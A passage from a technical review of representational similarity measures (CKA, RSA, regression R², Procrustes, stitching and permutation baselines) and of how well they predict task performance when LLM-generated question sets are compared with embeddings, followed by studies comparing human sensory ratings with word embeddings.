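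With the identity matrix, the sport and person patterns are equally common among the targets, but the decoder on Y amplifies the sport pattern nine times as much. The sport pattern therefore makes up 81/82 of the average squared readout from Y. The readout from S contains only the person pattern, so the similarity between the two readouts is 1/√82, or about 0.11.

Changing the mix of tasks does not fully correct for this amplification. Suppose a share p of the tasks are about sport and the rest are about people. L then scores 9√p/√(1 + 80p) and S scores √(1 − p)/√(1 + 80p). Even if only one task in ten is about sport, L scores 0.95 and S scores 0.32. S overtakes L only when p falls below 1/82. With the least-squares penalty, the scores are √p and √(1 − p), so S overtakes L as soon as most tasks are about people. Someone who knows which tasks matter should therefore consider the penalty as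 well as the targets.

In an appendix, Harvey and colleagues sketch a less extreme assumption about targets. They draw each target from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions of the input in which nearby inputs tend to get similar values. A length scale sets how far this similarity reaches, and as it shrinks to zero, E[zzᵀ] approaches the identity. CKA therefore corresponds to targets with no smoothness. They also consider the best case over unit-length targets instead of the average, but in the example this does not distinguish L alone from L with S. The best case is 2.25 for both, because the best target is the sport label either way.

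A decoding similarity compares two readouts with each other, not with the target. Suppose the target is +1 for texts A and D and −1 for B and C. Neither Y nor the pair of questions can linearly predict any of this target, so both readouts are zero and agree perfectly. A high CKA means that linear decoders on the two matrices tend to give similar outputs, which may or may not be accurate.

### Usable information

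This last target is predictable from the answers, just not linearly. A and D are the texts for which L and S have the same answer. Almudévar and Ortega work with a definition of information that takes such limits into account. It starts from a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. For a representation Z and a target T, let H_V(T | Z) be the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve from Z, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct value. Let H_V(T) be the lowest loss without access to Z. The usable information is the difference:

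I_V(Z → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | Z).

A predictor without access to the answers can do no better than 50:50 on the target "L and S have the same answer", which gives a loss of one bit. The best logistic classifier on the two answers also predicts 50:50 for every text, so the usable information is zero bits. If V also contains classifiers that use the product of the two answers, the usable information is one bit. Because the same answers can give either result, any statement about what a question set misses should specify the predictors. A linear V may be too narrow for a person who reads the answers and combines them freely, and too wide for a search engine that computes only inner products.

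Almudévar and Ortega then predict one representation from another. With the report's two matrices, they would measure how much usable information about the texts Y holds beyond what X provides. They assume that the encoder is deterministic and that each predictor outputs a Gaussian distribution with fixed variance. The loss is then the squared error plus a constant, so the best predictor is a least-squares fit, and the normalised score is the variance-weighted R² of the answers-to-embedding regression. The unexplained share, which is the regression form of the shortfall, is therefore the normalised amount of information about the texts that Y contains and that predictors in V cannot recover from the answers.

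They also prove that a larger family never lowers this R². In their experiments with trained image classifiers, affine maps always fitted at least as well as rotations with one scale factor, and those fitted at least as well as pure rotations. An R² from a neural network is therefore not comparable to one from a linear regression, and a question set can appear more complete just because someone fitted a more flexible model.

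### Why reconstruction is sufficient but not necessary

Suppose a map ψ in V reproduces the embedding exactly, so that Y = ψ(X) for every item. For any predictor h in V that performs a task from Y, applying ψ to the answers and then h to the result gives the same predictions. If V is closed under composition, meaning that chaining two maps in V gives another map in V, this combined predictor is also in V. X therefore supports the task at least as well as Y does. If an inverse map in V also reproduces X from Y, the same argument works in reverse, and the two matrices support every task equally well. Almudévar and Ortega use this argument to prove that mutual reconstruction guarantees equal task support for every target that is a function of the input.

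If the answers reproduce the embedding, no task can have a positive shortfall, even if the embedding doesn't reproduce the answers. The two answers, L and S, together reproduce the embedding Y linearly, so any linear rule on Y has an equivalent rule on L and S.

The converse fails because a task may depend on only part of the information in a representation. S supports the person labels as well as Y does, but explains only a tenth of Y's variance. Two representations can perform equally well on a task even if they discard different irrelevant details. So a low R² is weak evidence that a question set will do badly on any particular task.

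The guarantee also requires perfect reconstruction, and an R² that is merely high promises much less. Consider a target that is itself a direction in the embedding, and let s be the share of Y's total variance along that direction. The regression error in that direction cannot exceed the total error, so

R² for the target ≥ 1 − (1 − R²)/s.

L leaves 10% of the variance unexplained. The sport coordinate has 90% of the variance, so its R² is guaranteed to be at least 0.89 (it is actually 1.00). The person coordinate has 10%, so its guaranteed minimum is 0, which is also its actual R². If an embedding's variance is spread evenly over 300 dimensions, each dimension has a third of a percent. An overall R² of 0.99 then guarantees nothing for any single dimension, because the missing 1% could include all of that dimension's variance. This is a worst case, since the average R² over all 300 dimensions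 is still 0.99. But a task that someone chose because the question set seemed weak on it may well be close to the worst case.

One can also start from a high CKA. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that a linear CKA near 1 forces a good fit by rotation and scaling, and therefore a high regression score. For a question set with no more columns than the embedding, their bound amounts to

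1 − R² ≤ √(2r(1 − CKA)/D).

Here D is the participation ratio of Y, an effective number of dimensions that equals the true number when all have the same variance, and r is the rank of the difference between the two inner-product matrices after scaling them to the same norm. This rank is at most q + d. For L, r is 2 and D is 1.22, so the bound guarantees an R² of at least 0.86; the actual value is 0.90. The bound weakens quickly with size. With 600 questions, 768 embedding dimensions, D = 50 and the largest possible r, CKA would have to exceed 0.9998 to guarantee an R² of 0.9. Below about 0.98, the bound guarantees nothing. They also prove sharper bounds for representations that vary smoothly without changing rank, but these contain constants that one would have to estimate.

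Harvey and colleagues relate decoding to the Procrustes distance, which is the difference that remains between two representations after the best rotation. After suitable normalisation, a small distance guarantees that the readouts are close on average, but they can also be close on average when the distance is large, provided the differences are spread over many dimensions.

Almudévar and Ortega tested the one-way relationship on their 58 vision models. For each pair of layers, they kept the classifier trained on one layer, learned a small map from the other layer to the classifier's input, and divided the resulting accuracy by the classifier's original accuracy. As R² approached 1, the probability that this ratio exceeded 0.95 also approached 1. Many pairs with a low R² also had a ratio above 0.95, as the theory allows.

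They also compared two levels of detail in CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes grouped into 20 broader ones. The ratio was at least as high for the broad classes as for the detailed ones, apart from a few exceptions at the top of the range, which they attribute to optimisation noise. This fits another of their theorems, that two representations equivalent for a detailed task are also equivalent for any coarser version of it. Question sets should behave the same way, falling short first on fine distinctions.

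The evidence has limits that matter for question sets. All the models were supervised image classifiers, none were Transformers, and the comparisons paired fully connected networks with each other and convolutional networks with each other. The close match between the rotation-and-scale fit and CKA or RSA comes only from the fully connected networks, which account for 2,205 of the 12,459 pairs of layers. Another common measure, SVCCA, which keeps only the highest-variance directions before applying CCA, tracked that fit less closely, with an R² of 0.650. Every pair also consisted of two layers of learned numbers. A matrix of yes/no answers differs from an embedding in ways that two layers of similar networks do not differ from each other, so the same relationships may be looser when comparing answers with embeddings.

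### Repeated questions

Asking "Is it about sport?" a second time provides no new information if the answer is always the same. It does change the layout of X. The inner-product matrix XXᵀ is a sum with one term per question, so asking a question nine times multiplies its term by nine. For the four texts, this has a large effect on CKA and RSA and none on the unpenalised regression:

| Questions in X | Linear CKA | Spearman RSA | R², Y from X | Labelled correctly |
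|---|---|---|---|---|
| L and S once each | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |
| L twice, S once | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |
| L nine times, S once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |
| L once, S twice | 0.54 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |
| L once, S nine times | 0.22 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |

Nine copies of L bring CKA to exactly 1 because Y has nine times as much variance along its sport coordinate as along its person coordinate, and the copies reproduce that ratio. In the decoding interpretation, the penalty that yields CKA makes each weight the covariance of one column with the target, whatever the other columns contain. Every copy gets the same weight as the original, so the readout grows ninefold. Least squares would divide one weight among the nine copies and leave the readout unchanged.

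Yamins and Nayebi prove that this effect has no lower limit for CKA. Their subject is the comparison of neural networks with brains. Their main theorems concern networks without redundant units that solve sufficiently hard tasks, and show that a linear match between two such networks at neighbouring layers forces individual units to match as well. CKA and RSA do not fit into this picture because they also depend on how many copies of each unit a network has. In their construction, one network has M copies of one feature and a single copy of another, and a second network has the numbers reversed. The networks divide the outgoing weights among the copies, so they compute the same function, and an invertible linear map turns one representation into the other. Their CKA is

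2M/(M² + 1),

which is 0.80 for M = 2, 0.22 for M = 9 and 0.02 for M = 100. Linear regression scores 1.00 in both directions every time. So a CKA near 1 forces a high R², but even a perfect R² puts no floor under CKA.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer. It shows that a broad class of parameter changes that leave the output the same for every input can only add, duplicate or scale hidden features. Duplication and scaling change how much each feature contributes to the item-by-item similarity matrix. In the paper's examples, two tiny networks that compute the same function can have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices, and two that compute different functions can have highly correlated ones.

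Theiss and colleagues prove that, in networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) and similar types, adding hidden units widens the range of possible similarity scores up to a limit that does not depend on the function. If the inputs are affinely independent, as they typically are when there are fewer inputs than input dimensions, the scores can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 for any reference matrix. These results describe what is possible, not what training usually produces. When Theiss and colleagues select the parameters with the smallest norm, they often get a single geometry that stays the same as the network gets wider. A question set has less freedom than a network, because repeating a question can only multiply its contribution by a whole number, but no constraint comparable to a minimum norm determines how many questions about sport a language model generates.

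Yamins and Nayebi suggest counting each distinct feature once and scaling it to unit length, so that all features have equal weight. For the four texts, this undoes the repetition in either direction and returns CKA to 0.78. CKA stays below 1.00 because the embedding still has its nine-to-one ratio. Applying the same rule to an embedding would require knowing which of its directions count as features. Scaling also gives rare questions a lot of influence. Equal weighting makes scores easier to compare across question sets, but it is still a choice about what should count.

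They also predict that, among networks that perform their tasks well, ridge regression scores should track performance and behaviour better than unadjusted RSA or CKA. They acknowledge that Bo and colleagues found the opposite in 2024, but note that this comparison included networks with random, untrained filters. Training changes a network's layout and behaviour together, which could favour measures sensitive to layout. This explanation is plausible, but they leave testing their prediction to future work.

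### Near-duplicates in real question sets

Real question sets contain few exact copies but many questions with similar answers. Sun and colleagues' text-similarity filter removes paraphrases, but it may keep both "Is it about football?" and "Does it describe a match?", which may have nearly the same answers throughout a news archive. Questions in Oda and colleagues' hierarchy overlap by design, because a yes to a specific question usually implies a yes to its parent.

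Questions that partly overlap have much the same effect as copies. If nine questions have equal variance and every pair of answer columns has a correlation of 0.7, the variance along their shared direction is 1 + 8 × 0.7 = 6.6 times that of a single question. Their effect on CKA is much like that of six or seven copies of one question, plus some smaller differences. A topic's influence therefore depends partly on how many questions the language model happened to write about it.

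Such repetition could easily inflate CKA when the questions come from clusters in an embedding. If large differences in the embedding produce more clusters, and therefore more questions, the repeats will tend to fall along the embedding's largest directions, as the nine copies of L do. A set of 5,000 questions might then have a higher CKA than a set of 500 without supporting any additional task. Comparing the two sets' regression scores on new items would help distinguish added information from repetition. One could also remove questions whose answers the remaining questions predict almost perfectly and see how much CKA changes.

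Repeating a question affects ridge regression less than CKA, but it still has an effect. Ridge regression spreads the weight across the copies, which reduces the penalty. In the four-text example, with the earlier penalty of λ = 1 on the summed error, R² is 0.75 with one copy each of L and S. It rises to 0.97 with nine copies of L and to 0.77 with nine copies of S. Choosing λ again for each question set reduces this effect but cannot always remove it, because the same λ applies to all the questions.

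Repetition can also add information if the answers contain errors. If a model answered each of nine wordings of a question incorrectly 10% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. A regression can also reduce the effect of these errors by averaging the nine columns. The same language model's errors on similar wordings are probably far from independent, so the actual gain would be smaller, but removing every near-duplicate would still discard some of it.

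It is also possible to think of a question set as a sample from all the questions that a given procedure might have produced. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, analyse this kind of sampling for neurons. They study the distance between the two centred inner-product matrices, each divided by its number of columns, which is an unnormalised relative of CKA. Under mild conditions, they bound the variance of their estimate of the squared distance in terms of

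ε = 1/n + 1/q + 1/d,

where n, q and d are the numbers of sampled items and columns. The variance is at most a constant times (squared distance × ε + ε²), and the rate does not depend on how complex the space of possible inputs is. They recommend sampling items and columns in similar numbers, because the smaller number soon limits the precision. With 674 questions and 10,000 texts, for example, the first two terms of ε add up to 0.0016. Ten times as many texts would reduce this sum by only about 6%, but twice as many questions would reduce it by 47%.

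Xiong and colleagues also prove that CKA itself has no unbiased estimator. Comparing each sampled column with itself inflates the terms in CKA's denominator, especially when there are few columns. Small differences in CKA between question sets of very different sizes therefore need careful interpretation, even if neither set contains duplicates.

Their analysis assumes that columns are drawn independently, which is not true of a set that has been pruned or generated from contrasts. Larger samples also do not correct a biased sampling procedure. Yamins and Nayebi show that if some features are more likely to be sampled than others, the inner-product matrix converges to one that weights those features more heavily. If a set of prompts produces nine questions about sport for every one about people, more questions from the same prompts will make the CKA estimate more precise, but its value will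 still depend on that ratio.

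## Controlled tests of the similarity measures

In theory, geometric scores and task scores can disagree widely. Researchers have used two methods to study how often this happens with real representations. Some alter a representation in a way whose effect they know and check whether the score changes. Others collect many neural networks and check whether pairs with similar representations also behave alike.

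### Deleting detail and moving outliers

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) sets two requirements for a similarity measure. The measure should respond to changes that affect what a representation is good for (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity).

The researchers tested sensitivity on the last layer of BERT, a language model with 768 dimensions per layer. They deleted the layer's principal components, starting with those of least variance, and trained a linear classifier on the rest to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. A change counted as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random starting points (seeds). The Procrustes distance passed this threshold when about 85% of the components were gone and accuracy had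 fallen from 80% to 70%. Linear CKA passed it only at 97%, when accuracy was 63% and chance was 50%. PWCCA, a weighted form of canonical correlation analysis, passed it earliest, at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

In the four-text example, deleting the second coordinate of Y also makes the person labels unrecoverable, yet the CKA between the old Y and the new one is 0.994. Ding and colleagues explain this with two representations that have the same principal directions but different sizes along them. Procrustes compares the sizes, while CKA compares their squares, so the largest directions dominate the CKA score. A question set that captures broad topics but misses the details within them resembles an embedding without its small components, so this deletion test is probably the most relevant one for measuring what the questions miss.

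PWCCA did worst on specificity. It rated the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds as less similar than the seventh layer and any other layer within a single model. CKA did best, probably because it mostly ignores the small components, where differences between seeds tend to lie. Ignoring small components also made it fail the deletion test.

They then measured how well distance correlates with differences in performance. Within each collection of representations, they took the most accurate one as a reference and correlated each other representation's distance from it with the difference in accuracy between the two. The table gives Spearman correlations for the language models.

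| What varies | Task | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

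All three measures do well when the representations differ a lot and badly when only the seeds differ. One possible reason is that accuracy varied less in the last two rows. Comparing a set of 10 questions with a set of 1,000 is probably more like the first rows, and choosing between two good sets of 500 is more like the last rows.

A measure can also give a low score to two representations that work equally well. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, copy a representation and move some of its items a distance c in one direction. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to that direction, the network's output doesn't change at all. They prove that as c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

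ρ/(1 − ρ) × (‖mean of the unmoved items‖² / mean squared length of all items) × √D,

where ρ is the share of items that stay in place and D is the original's participation ratio. After centring, moving one item is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way, so a single outlier is the case ρ = 1/n. Moving text A far away brings the CKA between the old and new Y down to 0.37. With 10,000 items, a D of 50 and an outlier that started at average length, the limit is 0.0007.

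Davari and colleagues also describe an optimisation procedure that raises or lowers CKA with little effect on the network's behaviour. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, the procedure can produce chosen CKA values for several layers at once. Noise has a similar effect to an outlier. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can reduce their CKA to roughly √(k/n) or less, where k is the number of dimensions without the noise. A large block of questions that a language model answers at random would have much the same effect on X.

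Outliers are less of a problem for question sets, because two rows of q yes/no answers can be at most √q apart. Many encoders also limit outliers by scaling every vector to unit length. An embedding without this scaling is worth checking for a few extreme items, such as empty or garbled texts. These would also distort the variance-weighted R², because they would account for most of the total variance. They would barely change Spearman RSA, since each item is in only a fraction 2/n of the pairs.

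### Benchmarks with many networks

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) ran 24 measures through six tests on language, vision and graph networks. One test correlates the similarity of two networks with the difference in their accuracy, and another with the difference in their individual outputs. Three check whether a measure separates groups of networks that were trained differently, such as on true labels or on random ones. The last checks whether similarity falls with the distance between layers. The table shows the results for BERT on film reviews. The scores are areas under a precision-recall curve for the three group tests and Spearman correlations for the others, with signs arranged so that higher is always better.

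| Measure | Accuracy difference | Output difference | Random labels | Shortcut cues | Augmented data | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Linear regression | −0.38 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

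No measure is best everywhere. Across all tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The first column matters most for the shortfall on a task, but it also has the weakest results. Two networks can be equally accurate and make mistakes on different items, so a measure may track individual outputs without tracking accuracy. The networks in the first two tests also differ only by seed, as in the hardest of Ding and colleagues' tests.

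Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, got a more favourable result with a wider range of networks. They trained linear classifiers on the representations of 19 vision models for 20 datasets, and compared the classifiers' predictions and errors. Linear CKA and Procrustes agreed best with these comparisons. Linear predictivity, a score based on ridge regression, agreed only moderately, and on one dataset it didn't visibly separate trained models from untrained ones.

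This evidence against regression is weaker than it looks. Yamins and Nayebi's objection that training changes layout and behaviour together applies to the untrained models. Bo and colleagues also averaged the two directions of the regression and used correlations for single dimensions, so their score is not the variance-weighted R² of the answers-to-embedding regression. They do cite a warning about both kinds of measure from Cloos and colleagues, who found that artificial data optimised to match brain activity could score highly on CKA and linear predictivity without encoding the variables that the task required.

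*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) combined several similarity measures for vision models and brain regions, and the combined score recovered known groupings better than any single measure. According to the paper's discussion, the individual measures are still needed to see which property makes two representations similar.

### Similar representations with different predictions

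Adversarially robust image classifiers learn from images altered slightly to provoke errors. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested the claim that such networks all converge on nearly the same solution. On ImageNet, a large photo collection, more robust networks had more similar representations, but their predictions agreed less. They then split the images by whether two networks gave the same prediction. Similarity was higher on the images where predictions differed, as measured by CKA, Procrustes and a topological measure. Overlap among the ten nearest neighbours was lower there, by less than one neighbour. On two other image collections, only neighbour overlap rose significantly with robustness.

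The cause was in the final classification layer. Replacing each network's classifier with a newly trained linear one made predictions agree more, even though accuracy fell. So the representations may well have been as similar as the scores implied, and the original classifiers may have used them differently. This failure matters less for question sets, because anyone who uses X for a task has to fit a new predictor to it anyway.

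Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found a similar reversal in language models. They gave 16 models 800 problems and compared the models' internal states. Mean CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least 10 solved. It was also higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher on harder problems. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, perhaps because few correct methods exist for a given calculation. This explanation came after the result and still needs testing.

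Similarity also depended on the layer. CKA averaged 0.875 before the point where a linear probe could first predict whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 after it. A probe trained on one model predicted another model's correctness 66% of the time, slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). Removing the directions the probe relied on changed 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. A representation can therefore contain information that has little influence on the output.

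The absolute values are harder to interpret. Models with random weights had a mean CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the architecture. The small number of problems may also have contributed, since the hard group had 201 and the easy group 224, while each model's state has more than a thousand dimensions. Because the groups are similar in size, the small samples alone probably don't explain the gap in similarity between them, but they do make it hard to know what a value near 0.9 means.

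RSA can also completely miss a change that the distance measure ignores. In *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady, 2026), people imagined different movements while electrodes recorded their brain activity. A standard correction moved each person's average to a common point. In the largest group, this cut the accuracy of identifying the person from 0.96 to chance, but left the dissimilarity matrices unchanged to within rounding error, because the correction preserves all distances within each person's data. Similarly, an embedding might add a constant offset to every article from one newspaper. A classifier could use the offset to identify the newspaper, but the offset would not affect Euclidean RSA on that newspaper's articles alone.

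Notaro and colleagues also trained a network to increase the CKA between people. Giving this goal more weight did not make the dissimilarity matrices agree better on new data (the correlation fell from 0.153 to 0.135). A question set chosen to maximise CKA could similarly fail to generalise to new items, so it should be scored on items that were not used to choose it.

### Similarity that does predict behaviour

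Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) report a clear positive result in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*. They paired 23 language models in all 276 possible ways, including each model with itself, and had the pairs play four cooperative games and complete four creative tasks. For each pair, they computed linear CKA on texts unrelated to the games and averaged it over all combinations of layers.

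More similar pairs cooperated better. In a game where one player gives a one-word hint and the other guesses the secret word, the predicted number of correct guesses was about 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. Novelty fell as similarity rose in all four creative tasks, although not always significantly. These effects remained after controlling for model size and differences in performance, and were consistent across four sets of texts, two ways of summarising the layers and four versions of CKA, including versions that correct for small samples. The association was strongest in early layers, which may mean that a shared understanding of words matters most.

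Differences in design could explain why this study found a link and the previous ones didn't. Potter and colleagues compared pairs of models whose average CKA ranged from 0.106 to 0.92, and looked at totals over many rounds. The studies of robust classifiers and reasoning compared subsets of inputs to test whether CKA was higher where two models agreed. But CKA on a subset describes how the items in it are arranged relative to each other, and that arrangement can be nearly identical in two models that disagree on every item. Potter and colleagues did not alter any representation, and models from one family tend to share training data as well as geometry, so the association doesn't show that similar geometry causes cooperation.

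### Stitching

Stitching measures similarity by testing whether one network can use another's representation. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, describe the usual procedure, which joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trainable affine layer and keeps everything else frozen. The similarity is the accuracy of the combined network, or its agreement with the second network. Almudévar and Ortega used a procedure of this kind to compute their accuracy ratio.

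The result depends on how one trains the joining layer. Task-loss matching trains it to produce correct final answers, and direct matching trains it to reproduce the second network's representation. Athanasiadis and colleagues consider task-loss matching too forgiving and direct matching potentially too strict, because direct matching also penalises errors that the later layers would ignore. Earlier work, including *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), had questioned task-loss matching. One failure of this method is that networks relying on different visual cues can still stitch together well.

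A question set can produce the same failure. Suppose that in a news archive, every article about sport mentions a person and no other article does. A joining layer could map the answers to S onto the embedding's sport coordinate, and a sport classifier trained on the embedding would always be right, even though S contains no questions about sport. Direct matching amounts to the regression from answers to embedding followed by a classifier trained on Y, so it would give the same result on this archive. Only articles that break the pattern would reveal the difference.

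Athanasiadis and colleagues generate new images that the first network represents almost exactly as it does the originals. They train the layer that joins the two networks on these images, then test the combined network on ordinary ones. If the second network relies on cues that the first doesn't use, the new images will usually lack them, and the measured similarity falls. With this form of stitching, robust and non-robust classifiers appear less similar than earlier stitching studies had suggested. CKA requires no such training and takes much less computation, but it also can't show which cues a network relies on unless the inputs separate them.

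### Why unrelated matrices score above zero

With few items and many dimensions, linear CKA is well above zero even for unrelated matrices. To see why, shuffle the rows of X so that each text gets some other text's answers. Averaged over all possible shuffles, every text has the same inner product with itself, and every pair of texts has the same inner product with each other. This average still overlaps with YYᵀ, because every item is similar to itself in both matrices. Working through the algebra gives an exact mean for the shuffled scores:

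mean shuffled CKA = √(D_X D_Y)/(n − 1),

where D_X and D_Y are the participation ratios. For unpenalised regression with q linearly independent questions, the mean shuffled R² on the fitted items is q/(n − 1). For RSA with a Pearson or Spearman correlation it is 0, since the average shuffle gives every pair the same dissimilarity. In the table, the second number in each cell is this mean for the four texts.

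| Questions | Linear CKA | R², Y from X | Spearman RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.11 / 0.37 | 0.10 / 0.33 | 0 / 0 |
| L | 0.994 / 0.37 | 0.90 / 0.33 | 0.87 / 0 |
| L and S | 0.78 / 0.52 | 1.00 / 0.67 | 0.87 / 0 |

S scores below the average for unrelated answers, even though it reproduces one coordinate of Y perfectly. L scores far above the average, but a third of all shuffles still group A with B and C with D, so even 0.994 is not significant with four texts. In a more realistic case with D_X = 20 and D_Y = 50, the mean shuffled CKA is 0.32 for 100 texts, 0.03 for 1,000 and 0.003 for 10,000.

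*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased CKA, which ranges from −1 to 1 and largely removes this baseline. A more general correction comes from Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. It works for any measure and starts by computing the score for K random shuffles, 200 in their simulations. The threshold τ is the score that marks the top 5% when the real score is included in the list. The calibrated score is

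max((s − τ)/(s_max − τ), 0),

where s is the real score and s_max the highest possible one. With a CKA of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.35, for example, the calibrated score is 0.10/0.65 = 0.15. A perfect score stays at 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s)/(K + 1).

Choosing the best of many scores creates another bias. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score, which rises with the number of layers even for random data. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all the layers at once, take the highest score again, and compare the original maximum with the maxima from the shuffled data.

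They applied both corrections to the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that networks become more alike as they grow more capable, even across images and text. They used 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 combinations of a vision model with a language model. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for overlap among the ten nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The overlap expected by chance is only k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, about 0.01 here, regardless of the number of dimensions. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no agreement between models after calibration, so the models seem to match in which items are neighbours but not in how close those neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian view.

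*From Plato to Aristotle*, a follow-up from October 2026, complicates the contrast. If two representations put all distances in the same order but one stretches the long distances, all their neighbour sets are identical, but their CKA can still be low. The drop in CKA therefore doesn't prove that the overall order of distances fails to converge. Such stretching doesn't affect rank-based RSA. The contrast may also depend on calibrating a maximum over layers.

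### Shuffling a question-answer matrix

Shuffling whole rows of X while keeping Y fixed, and recomputing the score each time, gives the null distribution for a question set. Shuffling each question's answers separately would preserve its share of yeses but break the correlations between questions. This usually raises D_X and therefore the baseline for CKA, so a set with many overlapping questions would face too high a threshold. If the analysis used the score to choose an encoder layer, a subset of the questions or a ridge penalty, each shuffle should repeat that choice.

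Gröger and colleagues note that the guarantee requires exchangeable items, so grouped data need restricted shuffles. This applies to the ten-word stretches of stories that Benara and colleagues used, because neighbouring stretches have similar content. Shuffling the stretches one by one would destroy this similarity and make the null distribution too narrow. Shuffling long blocks of consecutive stretches preserves most of the similarity.

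Almost any sensible question set will score higher on a large collection than it does after a full shuffle of the rows, and one whose answers come from Y itself certainly should. Shuffling rows only within topics is a harder test. If the real score is no higher than the scores from within-topic shuffles, there is no evidence that the questions capture anything about the layout beyond the topic. Neither shuffle corrects for repeated questions or for CKA's emphasis on large directions.

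Nearly all the experiments in this section compare two neural networks, and none includes a matrix of named answers. They show that CKA can miss the loss of useful detail and can fall without any loss of function, and both should hold whatever the columns mean. We can't infer from the correlations for BERT or vision models how often this happens with question sets. A direct test would copy the deletion experiment of Ding and colleagues by removing the questions on one subject at a time from a large question set and checking whether the drop in each geometric score tracks the drop in task accuracy. The accuracy differences should keep their sign, because X can also do better than Y.

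## Human ratings compared with embeddings

People have filled in many question-answer matrices for psychology experiments. In a typical study, participants rate how strongly they experience a word's meaning by touch, hearing and so on, and the average rating for each word on each question becomes one entry in X. Several research groups have compared these ratings with embeddings of the same words.

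### Predicting sensory ratings

*Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (Chen, Parti and colleagues, 2026) reports answers to eleven questions about each of 3,000 Chinese words. Six concern the senses: sight, hearing, taste, smell, touch and interoception (sensations from inside the body, such as hunger). The other five concern actions of the hand, foot, mouth, head and torso. At least 20 people rated each word from 0 (not at all) to 5 (greatly).

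They used ready-made word embeddings from Tencent AI Lab as Y. These covered 2,859 of the words. For each question, they fitted a ridge regression to predict a word's average rating from its embedding. They split the words into ten parts and predicted the ratings in each part with a model fitted to the other nine.

The Spearman correlation between predicted and real ratings averaged 0.62 over the eleven questions. It was highest for sight (0.78) and lowest for taste (0.39). It was also high for hearing and low for smell. Chen and colleagues relate the low correlations to how hard it is to put tastes and smells into words.

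Taste and smell have fairly high R² values despite their low rank correlations. The skew of the ratings, which Chen and colleagues mention, may explain the difference. More than 80% of the words score below 1 on taste and on smell, so R² depends mainly on separating the few food words from everything else, while the rank correlation depends mainly on the order of the thousands of words that have almost no taste. They also suggest that a weak signal made the ridge penalty compress the predictions, which blurred the ranks. This seems less likely, because a weak signal should also lower R² on held-out words.

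Squared error, a third score, gives yet another ranking of the senses. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) also predicts sensory ratings from word embeddings. It reports the lowest squared error for taste and smell, and concludes that patterns of word use capture these senses well. But squared error tends to be lower for questions whose answers vary little. In the Chinese ratings, taste has a variance of 0.52 and sight 0.89, so with equal R² the squared error for taste would be 42% lower. R² is probably the most useful of the three scores for finding words about food.

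The predictions also cover a narrower range than the real ratings, as two of Chen and colleagues' examples show:

| Word | Question | People | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| breakfast | taste | 4.50 | 3.04 |
| breakfast | smell | 3.90 | 2.31 |
| longing | interoception | 4.15 | 3.61 |
| longing | sight | 1.45 | 2.10 |

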